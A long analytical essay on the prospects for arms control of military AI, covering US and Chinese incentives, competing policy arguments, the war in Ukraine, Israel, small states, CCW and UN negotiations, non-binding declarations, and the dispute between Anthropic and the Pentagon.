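Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of public release, and he ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts with AI companies. He judged that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not reliably do what its users intend). The Pentagon had already asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems in 2026.

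A government that thinks this way will see any limit on decision-support systems as a loss. The United States also has a reason to resist limits on autonomous weapons, because China can build ships and drones faster and a war over Taiwan would be thousands of kilometres from home. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to offset China's numbers with thousands of cheap autonomous machines, but it had reportedly fielded only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. A limit would therefore affect weapons the United States plans to field more than ones it already has, which might make it slightly easier to accept now than in five years.

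The United States also has reasons to want some limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the "ultimate threat" is somebody using AI and biological data to stumble on something ten times worse than Covid. That risk is a reason to control who gets the most capable models. The danger of an accidental nuclear war is a reason to keep AI out of launch decisions. The United States could accept both limits without slowing down Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system.

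### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military planners describe modernisation in three stages. A mechanised army has engines and armour, an informatised one links its sensors and weapons through networks, and an "intelligentized" one uses AI to process information, support commanders and run uncrewed weapons. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

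According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, Chinese planners wanted to use big data and AI to find weak points in the American network of bases, satellites and command posts, then strike those points with precision weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China's army displayed large underwater drones, four-legged robots and uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters, though a parade is little evidence of how well such machines work.

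China has a strong reason to want decision-support systems. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its military press has complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software could make up for some of this inexperience, but China also lacks the combat data to train it because it has not fought. The researcher Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found that Chinese defence experts doubted whether their systems were trustworthy and whether their networks would keep working in a war.

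The Communist Party also insists on controlling the army, so it probably has little wish to let software start a war. It would then give up almost nothing by promising to keep people in charge of major decisions, but much more by accepting limits on software that recommends targets or on mass-produced drones.

### Two readings of China's position

China is behind the United States in advanced chips and the most capable models, but it generates more electricity, builds data centres faster, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. American writers agree on most of this but draw opposite conclusions.

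Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. China had nothing like it. Ferguson thinks Xi could reasonably fear a disabling cyberattack before China's military build-up is complete. That fear could lead Xi to negotiate, or to strike first by taking control of shipping to Taiwan and of TSMC's chip factories there. China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

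He therefore wants Washington to offer détente, including an arms control agreement that covers AI. The two governments would also use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons. He adds that the United States is overstretched. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and the war against Iran used up missiles that will take many months to replace.

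Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think China wants talks because limits would slow the United States, which is ahead, and let China catch up. In their view, American agencies and courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations ignored it. Inspectors could not help much, because the same model can both write a legal brief and plan a fraud. They want Washington to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power and skilled staff.

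Their evidence about China's intentions includes a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's software against about 30 targets and broken into roughly four. The campaign took place months after China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. This shows that China will exploit access to American technology. It is weaker evidence that China would break an agreement, because governments routinely spy on countries they have treaties with.

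Ferguson offers little evidence that Xi fears an American attack. He cites an article in which China's security chief called for research on the risks of new technology and for special protection of strategic assets, but security chiefs say such things in calm times too. His point about money is stronger for missiles than for AI, because private companies pay for most American data centres.

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, whereas Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Six months have already passed since that estimate. If the American lead is that short, China has less reason to panic, and the United States has less to offer in negotiations over limits.

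Dodge and Hochberg mostly attack limits on AI as a whole, which they call a category error because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. That is a good objection to a cap on computing power. It hardly applies to a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since such a ban would not slow the leader in AI or help the follower catch up.

Dodge and Hochberg's own estimate of how long the American advantage will last also gives Washington a reason to negotiate. They put the half-life of the West's hold on chips and chipmaking tools at five to ten years, though they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this estimate. With a half-life of five years, the advantage would fall to 76 percent of its present size in two years and 25 percent in ten. An advantage that shrinks this quickly is worth trading early. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that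 China would drop the deal once it had caught up, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. The best deal for Washington would therefore deliver its benefits early or leave China no reason to break it later.

### What the Cold War suggests

Ferguson says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, whereas China needs to discuss them because it is still behind. The talks on missile numbers fit his claim about the Soviet Union. In June 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. Negotiations opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based missiles as the United States.

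But the Soviet Union accepted other limits much earlier. In 1963, when the United States had over six times as many warheads, it signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and agreed to a hotline. Neither agreement stopped it from catching up, since it could still test underground and build missiles. The Baruch Plan would have stopped it, but the Soviet Union rejected that plan in 1946, at the start of the period that Ferguson compares to the present.

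China's record is similar. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud, tested its first bomb a year later and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. A weaker power therefore seems willing to accept limits that let it catch up but not ones that would keep it behind. The best precedent for Ferguson's argument is Japan, which accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it could not win a shipbuilding race. Chinese leaders probably think they can win the AI race, or at least catch up.

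Dodge and Hochberg's main precedents are German and Soviet cheating. Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty are a poor guide to a bargain that China would accept freely, because the victors imposed those limits and then chose not to enforce them. Soviet behaviour is more relevant, and it varied with what the United States could see. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. But it agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar after satellites had found it, and it destroyed its INF missiles while inspectors watched.

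This record supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument about limits that are hard to check and that a state would gain a lot by breaking. They are also right that open societies find it harder to cheat. After President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons, a CIA official secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. The Soviet Union hid an entire biological weapons programme for much longer. But this is no reason to refuse limits that rivals can check or would gain little by breaking.

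The Cold War also shows that the United States can deny a rival technology while negotiating with it. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. These controls were in place when the superpowers signed every major arms control treaty of the period. Companies sometimes evaded them. In the early 1980s, for example, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

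Today's controls have gaps too. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to rent such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg see these cases as reasons for stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement may slow China down, but it will also make Chinese leaders more afraid of falling permanently behind, and Ferguson is right to worry about how they might respond.

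### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Under President Trump, the United States and China went further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, although CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs.

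In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in at least two ways:

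- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

The first version would prohibit the drone that apparently chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. The second version would also allow nearly everything in Hegseth's strategy, because no American plan is known to let software start a war by itself.

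China has not publicly described the understanding in these terms. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump warned at the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

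Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

These events do not settle the argument. China asked for cooperation while it was behind, as Ferguson and his opponents would both expect. Nothing the two governments have agreed to would slow American AI development, so the talks have not yet given China the advantage that Dodge and Hochberg fear. They have not brought the arms control that Ferguson wants either. For now the United States is following a little of each side's advice, as it did in the Cold War.

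A better test of China's motives would be a limit that required China to give something up. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of models like Mythos cannot work while they do this. If Beijing agreed to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models, and did so, that would support Ferguson's view. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because publishing models also brings Chinese companies users and influence.

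The US government has already shown it can stop a release at home. In June it told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew Mythos and a related model, Fable, until July. Dodge and Hochberg object that the order was too vague and that no leading model could meet its standard, because users can get around the safeguards on all of them.

### States at war

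Ukraine is short of soldiers and reliable radio links, and AI could ease both shortages. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million people were wanted for avoiding the draft. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population.

Terminal guidance helps with both shortages, because drones that withstand jamming need fewer flights per hit. If each flight takes 20 minutes, going from nine flights per hit to one or two would cut a pilot's time per hit from three hours to between 20 and 40 minutes. The same number of pilots could then hit several times as many targets.

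The shortage of soldiers is a stronger reason than jamming to adopt full autonomy. Both armies already avoid jamming by flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables, but each of these still needs its own pilot. Drones that found their own targets could let one person supervise many. Ukraine also has unusually good data for developing such drones. By late 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of battlefield video, which developers can use to train software.

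If Russia and Ukraine both gave up autonomous weapons, the war would depend more on how many soldiers each side has, which would favour Russia. Ukraine would therefore lose more than Russia from such a ban, even though Russian drones kill its civilians. Under similar pressure, Ukraine has already announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty. It would lose less from a narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people in towns, because its own drones mostly attack soldiers and vehicles near the front and supply lines behind it.

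Russia would also lose a way round jamming, and weapons that can look for moving targets far beyond the range of a pilot's radio. It has more soldiers to use instead, though it has to pay large bonuses to recruit them. Its best reason to want limits is probably the safety of its nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks, and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said software took over some of the drones when they lost their signal. Russia also keeps many of its nuclear missiles on trucks, and better American software might one day find them. But a rule against searching for missiles would be very hard to check, so the fear of losing them may lead Russia to build more weapons instead of negotiating.

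Israel relies on technology because it has only about ten million people, many enemies nearby and an army that depends on reservists. Limits could affect it in three ways:

- **Target recommendation.** In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. A rule requiring careful review would cost little if the army is right and a great deal if the magazine is.
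- **Missile defence.** Defensive systems may have only seconds to react. A rule requiring a person to approve each interception could make them useless, so Israel would insist on an exception.
- **Exports.** Israel sold a record $14.8 billion of arms in 2024. Among its products are autonomous weapons like Harpy.

Israel would benefit from rules on who may own cheap autonomous drones if they kept the drones away from Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. It has much less to gain from rules on how governments use these weapons, because armed groups would be unlikely to follow such rules.

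### States with small AI forces

Most countries could not win a race in military AI and do not expect to enter one. They are more likely to face these weapons than to use them, and they often cannot respond in kind, just as Ethiopia could not when Italy used gas against it. A rule would at least increase the damage an attack does to the attacker's reputation. Countries such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, would give up nothing by signing. Their support for limits is therefore sincere, but it is little evidence of whether states with more at stake would follow.

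Some small states could gain from autonomous weapons. Taiwan, for example, planned to buy about 50,000 drones in 2026 and 2027 to help resist a Chinese invasion. A Ukrainian drone with AI guidance can cost $500, while an F-35 fighter costs roughly $80 million, as much as 160,000 of those drones. Drones cannot do everything a fighter can, but a country that could never afford a modern air force might still use them to sink landing craft and destroy supply trucks. This would be easier if software let the drones operate without a radio link or trained pilot.

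Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz makes cheap weapons look even more attractive. The United States and Israel killed Iran's leader and destroyed much of its armed forces, yet, as Ferguson points out, Iran closed the strait mostly with threats, a few drone attacks and some mines. Few of these weapons needed AI. Other weak states could still conclude that cheap machines would protect them better than a treaty, especially if their stronger neighbour has not signed it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states reasoned in much the same way when they left the landmine treaty.

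Small states that expect cheap drones to protect them could be wrong. A stronger neighbour can buy them too, and can usually buy more. Drones help a small state most when it only has to stop an invader from crossing water or open ground, and less when the enemy can bombard its cities from a distance. The state's internal enemies may also get them. Mali's government bought armed drones from Turkey to fight insurgents, who now attack its troops with modified commercial drones. Governments in this position have a reason to limit sales even if they want to keep their own drones.

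Small states would also gain more from some limits than from others. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would protect them and require them to give up little. If the United States and China kept the most capable models to themselves, small states would be safer from some criminals and terrorists, but they would depend on those two governments for their defence against cyberattacks. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it allowed only some countries to have nuclear weapons, and many governments might object to a similar division for AI.

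The main incentives for each group are:

| States | Main reason for limits | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Avoiding an accidental nuclear war | Its lead in AI is a major military advantage |
| China | Fear of what the United States could do with its lead | Some limits would make that lead permanent |
| Ukraine | Protecting its people from Russian autonomous drones | It is short of soldiers |
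| Russia | Protecting its nuclear forces | Autonomous drones can attack despite jamming |
| Israel | Keeping cheap autonomous drones from armed groups | Technology makes up for its small population |
| Small states far from enemies | They cannot retaliate in kind | They could lose access to useful technology |
| Small states beside a stronger enemy | The enemy may have better AI | Cheap drones could make an invasion too costly |

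## What limits on military AI exist today?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Armed forces that use it must still obey the general law of war, and some also face national rules, suppliers' terms of use or promises their leaders have made. Most international agreements on the subject since 2023 are not legally binding, and there is little sign that they have changed how armies fight.

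### Is the law of war enough?

International humanitarian law, the law of war, covers every weapon, including those guided by AI. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precaution requires attackers to check their targets, spare civilians where feasible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The fullest version of these rules is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, though the United States accepts the basic rules as customary law.

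Russia thinks existing law is enough. Its delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there is no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). This position has some merit. It is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians where both are present, and a commander who does so is responsible even if software makes the final choice. A treaty that described forbidden designs in detail might also be out of date within a few years.

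JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments say the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Suppose an officer sends a drone to find and destroy fuel tanks in a district where the streets are empty. Twenty minutes later, the software picks a tank with a bus parked beside it. The officer's judgment that the attack was proportionate assumed empty streets. The law does not specify how long such a judgment stays valid or how large an area it can cover. An army that has a person approve every target and one that lets drones search for targets across a city for a day could both claim to obey it. More detailed rules could fill this gap without changing the law's basic principles.

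In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, recommended two such rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A lorry or a petrol station becomes a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it, which is much harder for software to recognise. The Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the second rule if, as investigators believe, the drone's software was looking for propane tanks.

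Many armies employ lawyers to review weapons and targets, so existing law affects conduct. It is harder to judge how well that law restrains AI-enabled targeting, partly because the Pentagon had not released its findings on the school in Minab.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a text, and they have not added a protocol since 2003.

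A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) binds only the states that separately accept it, yet any party to the convention can stop the others from adopting one. Even a state that would never accept a protocol has reasons to block it. The protocol could make the state's weapons look illegitimate, and allies or suppliers that had accepted it might refuse to help.

In 2019 the parties accepted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026.

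Defining the weapons was one of the hardest parts. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, covered systems that can pick out and attack targets by themselves, even if a person has set the criteria for those targets. In the final week, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the revised version should be read as referring to what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone that people normally fly would therefore count if its software could also choose targets.

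He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that soldiers have identified, such as one enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the system selects. On this reading, a drone sent to destroy any tank it can find is an autonomous weapon, while one sent against a particular column of tanks apparently is not. Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance seem to fall outside the definition because a pilot marks the target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia falls inside it if it did select its own target.

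The group reached consensus partly by leaving out disputed text. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations, so In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to human judgment set no standard beyond existing law.

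The report therefore does not require any army to change what it does, but it gives governments a shared definition, which they had lacked through a decade of talks.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Review Conference in November was to decide the next step. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia.

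Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and to the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules, so delegates spent the whole week in informal talks. Russian objections to observers had also forced the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings to proceed informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* and Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

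France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). If the diplomats are right, Russia's loud opposition was convenient for several governments that did not want to be seen blocking a treaty.

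Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November under which the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Inter Press Service that the text did not use the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil and other supporters of a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving without an agreement.

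The mandate requires the experts to work on a complete text and report back in 2028. The text does not have to be legally binding or forbid anything, and governments will decide its legal form only after the experts have drafted it. Any party can block the text or prevent it from becoming binding. Meanwhile, states may develop and use autonomous weapons as before.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument is modest progress for a process that began in 2014.

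Losing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than leaving the legal status open. The history of arms control suggests that states comply more when rules are clear, and that it makes little difference whether the rules are legally binding. A political commitment never to let software choose human targets could therefore restrain armies more than a binding protocol that only restated existing law.

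### Votes at the United Nations

In the General Assembly each of the 193 UN members has one vote and nobody has a veto, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, to which every member also belongs, votes on them before the Assembly does. The votes on autonomous weapons show how much support the Geneva consensus rule conceals:

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
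|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Finish the CCW elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

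The 2023 and 2025 counts are in United Nations (2023) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other states that voted against the 2026 resolution were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

Support for the resolutions has stayed almost level while their requests have become more demanding. The United States changed its position the most, switching from support to opposition in 2025. India voted against the 2023 resolution but did not vote against the 2025 one or abstain on it. China abstained both times.

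The 163 states that voted in favor may not all be ready to sign a treaty, since an "instrument" need not be binding. During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Britain, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained on it, but a year later they were among the states that reportedly resisted binding rules.

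China's position is also less favourable to a ban than it sounds. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off once launched and that learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly restrict China.

In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though it set up only informal exchanges of views in Geneva. No army is known to have changed its conduct because of any of these votes. They mainly show which states might join a treaty and make it more awkward to refuse one.

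### Declarations without legal force

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree, for example, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

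The declaration requires no inspections or reporting, and much of it resembles rules the Pentagon already had, so it probably changed little in the United States. It may have had more effect on smaller allies that had no policy of their own and needed a checklist.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined.

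The Spanish text was modest. It affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States would share information about their oversight only where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

That explanation fits a ban better than a text like this one, since testing a weapon properly usually helps the army that owns it. The American refusal may have more to do with the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. Either way, weakening a text does not guarantee that the great powers will sign it.

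### Who decides on nuclear use?

Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to make promises about launch decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two governments had said so together.

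The closest thing to a renewal of the agreement between Biden and Xi is the understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in November 2026. Even the narrower of his two versions would cover what Biden and Xi agreed, since a nuclear launch would surely count as a "major military operation". But China has not publicly confirmed the understanding.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did three states without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes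 this resolution and a broader one on military AI as a pioneering effort to understand the technology's consequences.

The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises, so their votes look inconsistent. They may have voted this way because the resolution covered whole systems, not just the decision to launch. Those systems include radars, satellites and communications networks, where armed forces may want AI to sort signals faster than people can. Nuclear powers also dislike giving other states any say over how they run their forces.

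These promises have probably not changed any government's conduct so far, since none is known to have been planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. They could still help if a future leader were tempted to allow it, because officers and allies could point to a public commitment. They do not cover a president who accepts bad advice from a language model, which is more likely to lead to disaster than a machine with launch authority.

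### National rules and company terms

The best-known national rule is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Commanders could meet the standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds targets by itself.

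Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems, including human-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks on ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

These reviews may lead engineers to test weapons more carefully, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish which systems it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever rejected one. The directive has not stopped the United States from pursuing autonomy, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

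Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and one passed in 2024 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2024 law also made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. These provisions make it harder to loosen the rules quietly, but they do not forbid autonomous weapons.

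Companies have tried to set limits too. After its employees protested, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It also let its contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, lapse in 2019. Other companies took over the work, and Maven later helped choose targets in Iran. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a harder test because its Claude models were already in use on classified networks. The company allowed most military uses but prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability. He did not object to such weapons in principle.

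The Pentagon answered that it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but it demanded the right to "any lawful use", arguing that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should decide how it uses its tools. That is a serious argument, since few people would want private companies to decide which wars a democracy may fight. Anthropic's reply was also reasonable, because a supplier may decline to sell something it considers unsafe, and the law did not clearly prohibit the uses that worried it.

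Anthropic refused to give way, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that could help foreign adversaries. The war against Iran began the next day, and the press reported that American forces used Claude in the opening strikes anyway because they could not replace it that quickly.

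Anthropic sued. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel order under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

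OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Its published terms prohibit using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends on the main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each target and which the Pentagon can change.

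The dispute changed some conduct. The Pentagon lost a favoured supplier, and many people who had never heard of the CCW learned about the question of autonomous weapons. But a company's terms cannot limit a government for long if the company's competitors will accept the work. The terms would be more effective if all the leading developers insisted on them or if Congress made them law.

### A treaty without the great powers, or a weaker text with them?

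Supporters of a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as campaigners did with landmines. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this if the CCW remains blocked. They could agree on a clear ban on autonomous attacks on people, and neither Russia nor the United States could weaken it.

States could also pursue a new protocol within the CCW. At the September meeting, Panama raised Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of parties to call a conference to consider one. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of 128. But the conference would probably still follow the custom of adopting protocols by consensus, so the proposal might face the same veto.

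The choice between a strict ban and a weaker text depends on how much each would change behaviour, and among which states. Suppose the states willing to accept a strict ban would otherwise carry out 5 percent of all autonomous attacks on people. With full compliance, the ban would prevent that 5 percent. A weaker text accepted by every military power would do better only if it prevented more than 5 percent of all such attacks. Nothing in the record of the American declaration or the REAIM texts suggests that they have met even this seemingly low threshold.

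A strict ban could also affect states that did not join. Banks and component makers in member states might refuse to deal with producers of the banned weapons, and allies might object to fighting alongside them. Public opinion could also help a ban succeed. In an October 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 percent of British respondents supported international controls on AI weapons. But people who support controls in general may not support them when the weapon is defending their own country.

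A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably affect states that don't join it less than the landmine treaty did. Many components of an autonomous drone are ordinary commercial electronics, and its most important part may be software that no supplier can withhold. Commanders also expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, whereas many armies that gave up mines thought they could do without them.

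A treaty negotiated outside the CCW might not attract every state that wants binding rules. South Africa wants to negotiate such rules but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, because separate forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea gave similar warnings. Their concern is reasonable, since a treaty among states that rarely fight could let states that fight more often stop negotiating.

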